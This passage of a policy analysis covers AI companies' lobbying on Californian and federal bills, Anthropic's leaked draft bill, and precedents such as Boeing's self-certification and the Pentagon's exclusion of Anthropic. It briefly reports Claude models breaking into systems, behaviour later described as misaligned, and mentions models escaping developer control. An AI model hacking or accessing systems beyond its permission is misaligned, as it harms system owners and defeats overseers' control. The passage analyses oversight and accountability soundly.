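| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Signed |
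| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse it | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse it | Refused |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | Musk supported it | Did not endorse it | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

Meta has been fairly consistent, saying for years that rules of this kind go too far. Musk's record is mixed, since he backed SB 1047, the stricter of the two Californian bills, but his company later sued to block Colorado's AI law and a Californian law on disclosing training data. Google's position is harder to reconcile with its leaders' warnings about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute advised both Google DeepMind and OpenAI to make their lobbying match their stated safety commitments.

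Amodei defended Anthropic's role in the debate over SB 1047 in a post on X dated 7 December 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), translates the post in full. Amodei writes that he concluded in 2024 that the bill would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was willing to stay neutral, and that all of them detested the bill. He says he therefore wrote several alternative versions, drafted most of Anthropic's letter to the legislature and tried to soften the industry's opposition. He thinks this nearly succeeded. He also says that one investor made mafia-style threats against him, while safety campaigners accused Anthropic of weakening the bill.

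The evidence doesn't settle which side was right. Legislators made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, but Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill. The veto is consistent with Amodei's view that the original bill had no chance, but it also means the concessions didn't produce a law that year. Musk's public support for the bill is an exception to Amodei's account of the industry, though xAI was then a small company.

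Amodei gives a similar account of SB 53, writing that Anthropic had drafted something stronger but the bill's sponsor had to compromise to keep another large developer neutral. He adds that the company has since promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing the Illinois law. These claims are more useful than a statement about Anthropic's intentions because officials in those states could confirm or deny them.

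### Subpoenas and campaign money

In August 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit campaigning for the bill. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Musk, and it demanded documents from Encode and several other nonprofits that had criticised the company. Calvin said the demand covered his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, former OpenAI employees and others.

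OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. That could justify questions about Musk's money, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's correspondence about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI broke no promise by sending the subpoenas, but they took up small organisations' time, made them pay legal fees, and could make others more hesitant to support a law that OpenAI dislikes.

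The companies and their leaders also spend money on elections, much of it through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. The best known is Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

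Brockman gave the money himself, so it does not prove what OpenAI as a company wanted. But in November 2026 he and Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would restrict developers far more than the RAISE Act does. He could believe that a patchwork of state laws is bad and an agreement among developers is good, but he had helped fund a campaign against the politician behind that less restrictive law.

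Meta has set up its own super PACs and had put about $65 million into them by early 2026, mainly for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The donation matches Anthropic's public position, and Amodei openly describes it as a way to counter Leading the Future. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, but for reasons that went far beyond AI. Google relies more on trade associations such as CCIA.

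Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no new donations in the quarter before the November 2026 elections, while the funds that support AI safety became major spenders.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Outsiders can seldom compare a developer's private wording with its public position so closely.

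The draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and examined each developer from time to time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it, and the Commerce Department could then have asked a federal court to stop the model. In return, the bill would have overridden some state AI laws.

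Safety campaigners were furious, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry". Their main complaint was about the power to block models. If an evaluator thought a model had a 5% chance of helping someone kill a million people within a few years, the expected toll would be 50,000 deaths, but a judge might well decide that the risk was not "imminent". The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met the test either, because it killed nobody and probably cost far less than $1 billion.

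Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now; the government stopped Fable 5 in June with a letter. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, it would have added a way to block models without removing any. But a developer could have argued in court that Congress had now specified when the government may block a model, and that officials should not use export controls to get around those conditions.

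Cimino compared the court process to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, whereas losing control of an AI system might be permanent. He also noted that the workplace law lets a court act before hearing the employer. His most practical objection was that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

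The clause on state laws was the clearest mismatch with Anthropic's public position. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Cimino said that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the draft left the states their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. But the draft clause was broader than the one Anthropic was defending in public, and he promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

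### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's answer

The leak led Calvin to publish a list of nine things he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim to put safety first. Amodei replied in October, and Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange.

| What Calvin criticised | Kind of conduct | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business | It began before his call to slow down |
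| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | The same |
| Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business | The same |
| Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Revised policy | The company needed flexibility |
| A weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Revised policy | The company needed flexibility |
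| A letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins were due to misconfiguration, not "misaligned goals" | Statement later withdrawn | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The comment that "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord | Public statement | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The draft bill | Lobbying | Anthropic could have handled it better |

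None of the nine is plainly a broken promise. The letter to Congress may be the most serious, because legislators could not check the claim themselves and it made Anthropic's models look safer. Anthropic corrected the claim, and its own assessment in September described the models' behaviour as misaligned.

The four items of ordinary business are more awkward than Amodei acknowledges. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress. That was a statement of intent rather than a pledge, and few people would expect a frontier developer to stop buying computers. But Anthropic has Claude do AI research, which is the process Amodei now wants the law to slow down. The work began before he said so, but that doesn't excuse it much, because the company could have cut it back afterwards. The 14-day wait is a small step in that direction.

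Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly choices for safety over the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list. He named nine of his own:

- support for SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular
- strict filters against biological weapons
- the delayed release of Claude Mythos
- the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- the dispute with the Pentagon
- support for export controls on chips
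- the refusal to sell to Chinese companies
- long public reports on its models
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

The cost of these choices varied. Publishing an essay costs little, but the dispute with the Pentagon was expensive enough that Anthropic warned investors about lost revenue. At the pessimistic June forecast of a $627 billion valuation, a gift of 5% of the company would be worth about $31 billion. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices cost Anthropic a great deal but thinks circumstances forced several of them on it.

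The list is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than money, but much weaker evidence about the draft bill. A company can give away billions of dollars and still prefer a law under which it is hard for the government to stop its models, perhaps because it trusts its own judgement more than the government's.

### The text that Amodei had not read

According to 凤凰网科技's translation of Amodei's December post, some congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's June proposals in legislative language, and he told his staff to go ahead. He said he never read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, whereas he had spent hours a day for weeks on the text of SB 1047. He admitted that his staff should not have made the document look like a complete bill and that the clause overriding state laws was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into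 Federal Legislative Text* reports him as saying that the team exceeded its task, but in the full post he also takes responsibility for the mistakes.

This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with what Anthropic said in October, when a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the company's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Amodei now describes the same document as a quick, pragmatic attempt that was not even a first draft of what he wanted. The post also says that what Anthropic publishes is no different from what it asks for in private, but Amodei can't have been sure of that in October if he had not read the text. Whether the broad clause was careless or deliberate, members of Congress received it as Anthropic's request, and a busy office might have copied it into a bill.

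Amodei made a better argument about the courts. He thinks an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody forces it to follow a careful process, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge will be more rigorous. The Boeing 737 MAX gives him some support. The Federal Aviation Administration had full power to refuse the aircraft but left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes. Yet the draft had a similar weakness, since it let developers pay their evaluators. The Food and Drug Administration is a counterexample, since it can refuse a new drug without asking a judge and its critics usually complain that it is too strict.

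He also promised that Anthropic would support the measures in his November essay, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that state laws could exceed. By then the promise about state laws required little of the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three main bills before Congress on 4 December would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic has both a sincere reason to oppose the licence requirement, based on Amodei's argument about courts, and a selfish one, based on its revenue. If the company does oppose it, legislators could ask what other way of blocking a dangerous model it would accept, and whether that would have worked on the models it sells now.

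## How governments have let conduct change a company's role

If Congress required developers to get a licence, officials would have to decide how far to rely on each developer's own tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long faced the same choice with Boeing. It withdrew part of the company's official role and later restored it. Other authorities have treated companies' conduct differently. A World Health Organization (WHO) treaty limits the whole tobacco industry's influence on health policy. The European Commission let AI developers help with a code of practice regardless of their records, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused a contract term.

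### Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

The FAA doesn't have enough inspectors to check everything that goes into an airliner, so American law lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit of employees acts on the FAA's behalf. They check parts of new designs and issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual finished aircraft are safe to fly. Boeing pays these employees, and a strict decision by one of them can cost the company a lot of money.

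In the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of some problems with the aircraft and failed to report them. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. Boeing kept other certification work. In September 2025 the FAA began a trial in which its inspectors and Boeing's issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of comparable results, it let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA still inspects and audits the factories.

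This was a sensible test, because the FAA could compare Boeing's inspectors with its own on similar aircraft. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how small a difference the trial could have detected. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, and the FAA's inspectors found faults in 20 of theirs. If Boeing's inspectors missed half the faults, they would report about 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 6% of the time, so the FAA would probably notice. If they missed a tenth of the faults, they would report about 18, and the FAA couldn't distinguish that from chance. Boeing's inspectors also knew they were on trial, which gave them a reason to be especially careful for those eight months.

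The role Boeing regained has little to do with what went wrong on the 737 MAX. The two aircraft that crashed had a bad design, and an inspector checking whether they matched the approved design would have passed them. Good results in the trial are therefore weak evidence that the FAA can rely on Boeing to judge its own designs. Congress dealt with that problem separately in a December 2020 law, which requires the FAA to approve new members of the unit and penalises managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against members of the unit, for example through their pay.

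### Keeping the tobacco industry out of health policy

Governments adopted the WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and more than 180 parties have joined it. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to make those meetings transparent, and to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry.

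The governments that negotiated the treaty judged the industry on its record. Internal documents released through American lawsuits showed that tobacco companies had known about the dangers of smoking for decades while disputing them in public. A WHO inquiry reported in 2000 that the companies had also tried to undermine the organisation's work on tobacco.

However, an individual company can't escape the rule by behaving better. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised almost $1 billion over 12 years to a new foundation for a "smoke-free world". The WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. This strictness prevents a company from regaining influence with a well-publicised gift, but it also means a company that really changed would gain no influence.

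It is hard to tell how well the rule works, partly because governments have applied it unevenly. The European Ombudsman has repeatedly criticised the European Commission for disclosing too little about its meetings with tobacco lobbyists. The 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which anti-smoking groups compile, covered 90 countries and found that more countries' scores had worsened than improved since the previous edition.

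Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) tested the treaty as a whole with data on cigarette consumption in 71 countries. Worldwide consumption did not fall faster after 2003 than before. In rich countries it fell further than they had forecast, and in poorer ones it rose above the forecast. These results don't show that Article 5.3 failed, since many governments had hardly applied it and the companies may have moved their marketing to poorer countries.

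Shannon Gravely and colleagues (2017) instead studied particular policies, such as high taxes and smoking bans, in 126 countries. Each additional policy a country adopted in full was associated with a fall in smoking of about 1.6 percentage points. The industry had fought many of these policies, so keeping it out of the decision probably helps reduce smoking if it leads a government to adopt more of them. Neither study measured whether excluding the industry has that effect.

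The case for applying the rule to AI is weaker. The guidelines assert a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. This is nearly true of cigarettes, because the companies earn more when people smoke more, so officials lose little by refusing to listen to them. AI developers and the public both gain from a model that is useful and safe, although they may disagree about how much risk to take. Officials also depend more on AI developers for information, because only the developer can give an inspector access to an unreleased model, while any laboratory can buy a cigarette and analyse the smoke.

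Governments could still copy parts of the rule, such as publicly disclosing every meeting with a developer. The guideline against voluntary agreements would be more controversial, because American policy on frontier AI currently relies on such an agreement.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice let developers help work out the details of their duties under the AI Act, which states those duties only in broad terms. Drafting began in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups and wrote the text, so developers could propose wording but not insist on it.

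Developers got better access than most participants because the experts held separate workshops with them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this access had helped the companies weaken the code. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The final version, published that July, lists only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and leaves developers to identify any others. Lobbying may have caused this change, or the experts may have decided that other laws deal with discrimination better.

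Developers did not need a good record to take part or to sign the code, but the benefits of signing depend on following it. The Commission said it would mainly check signatories against the code and might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

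Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only part of it. Both companies must still obey the Act, so they can stay in the market, but complying is less convenient for them than for full signatories. The code is therefore a mild example of rewarding good conduct with lighter supervision.

The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge its enforcement. Under another new EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025. A developer can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

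### The White House accord

The five main American frontier developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord therefore lets them write their own standards and arrange the checks on their compliance.

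The companies' records seem to have affected the text but not their roles. In one clause, they agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino links this clause to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. All six companies signed the same terms, and xAI, despite its F from the Future of Life Institute, got the same role in setting standards as Anthropic. The companies were not required to have kept earlier promises, such as those made at the White House in 2023.

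There is a reasonable argument for letting companies accept the controls regardless of their records, but it does not justify letting careless companies help decide what counts as a good control. A common minimum achieves most if careless companies join, because they may have to hire auditors for the first time, while careful companies would change little by promising what they already do.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no stated penalty for breaking it. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. This could make the audits worthless. Suppose each auditor independently has a 30% chance of approving a developer's poor controls. A developer that privately tries five auditors then has an 83% chance of getting at least one approval.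 Publishing every audit would remove most of this advantage.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text leaves room for later legislation, so both descriptions could prove right.

The government had also kept secret how it reviews frontier models. On 9 September, AI policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't check whether officials treat developers alike.

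### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Four days before Amodei signed the accord, a federal appeals court let the Pentagon keep treating his company as a national security risk. The case concerned the company's role as a military supplier, but the dispute began over whether a developer may limit how the government uses its model.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes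 possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused two days later. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from military supply chains under two statutes.

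The government set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon:

- Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation.
- It insisted on limits that went beyond the law.
- One of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad.
- It had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

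According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the executive's question to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

Only some of these reasons concern conduct. Refusing a contract term is conduct, and a customer can fairly take it into account, but criticising the government in the press is speech. Every developer can change a model by retraining it, so that ability can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

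### The August ruling

Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California over Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the statutes. Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in the company's favour on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

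Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's dealings with the press. The government replied that Anthropic's refusal alone would have led to the designation. Lin didn't accept this, because the Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years, and its officials hadn't mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

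The government's technical case was also weak. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

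The Pentagon's behaviour did not fit that claim either. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which makes little sense if he thought the company might sabotage the military. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos.

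Lin also ruled that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic a hearing first and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She struck down the wider bans, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

### The September ruling

Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

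Much of the difference between the two results comes from the wording of the statutes. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 act, as the majority read it, covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even if that person means well. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

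The majority also took a different view of Anthropic's lack of access to installed models. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions indefinitely. The Pentagon therefore "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might build its restrictions into a later model, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

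Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion, given the words around it, such as "sabotage". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the act doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar argument on behalf of technology contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

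Both courts could be right about the statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their findings on speech are harder to reconcile. Lin was also judging the bans of 27 February, which went well beyond military procurement, so the government might have had a worse motive for those than for the formal exclusion. But the formal exclusion relied on Michael's memorandum too, and the memorandum contains long complaints about Anthropic's public statements, so it is hard to believe that speech played no part.

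The majority's reading is also too broad. Any developer could train new restrictions into its next model, so under this reading any developer that enforces its terms of use could count as a risk. A customer who dislikes those terms can normally buy another product.

Anthropic has no clear way to regain its role. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in June. Accepting the Pentagon's terms might not help, because the government told Lin it feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

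On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

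### Tests, judges and ways back

| Case | Role at stake | Judge and test | Way to lose or regain the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Certifying finished aircraft | The FAA compares Boeing's inspections with its own | The FAA withdraws it and returns it in stages |
| Tobacco | A say in health policy | Governments exclude the whole industry | A company would have to leave the industry |
| EU code | Helping to draft, then lighter supervision | The Commission checks whether signatories follow the code, and a court can review fines | A company can sign, or stop following the code |
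| White House accord | Setting standards and arranging audits | Auditors whom the companies choose, with no published standard | None stated |
| Pentagon | Supplying AI to the military | The defense secretary decides what is a risk, and courts can review it | The secretary can reconsider |

A company can improve its position by behaving well only if it knows what officials are looking for. The EU code gives the clearest guidance, because a developer can read the commitments before signing. Boeing knew that the FAA would compare the two sets of inspections, although the public never saw the results. Anthropic had no such guidance. The Pentagon gave it a security clearance and later called it a risk, although its usage terms had not changed.

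Independent judges helped Anthropic by making the government produce its reasons, which filled four pages. But a court has to apply the test the legislature wrote, and in Anthropic's case much depended on whether a statute referred to an adversary or to any person. Courts are also slow, and the exclusion had been in force for more than six months before the appeals court ruled on it. A right of appeal therefore gives critics little protection when the statute's test is broad.

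No company in the five cases earned a larger say over what the rules should be through a good record. Boeing regained a role in checking, but the FAA still sets the standards. The developers who helped with the EU code and signed the White House accord were given their roles because they make AI. The tobacco companies lost their role because of the whole industry's conduct.

Boeing's trial is the most promising precedent for AI regulation, but a regulator couldn't copy it directly. Boeing builds hundreds of nearly identical aircraft a year, while a frontier developer releases a few dissimilar models, so alternating between government and company testers would take years to reveal anything. A regulator could instead plant ten flaws in a model and require the developer's testers to find at least eight. Testers who usually find 90% of flaws would pass about 93% of the time, and those who find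 only half would pass about 5% of the time. The test would be less reliable if the planted flaws were easier to find than those that arise in training.
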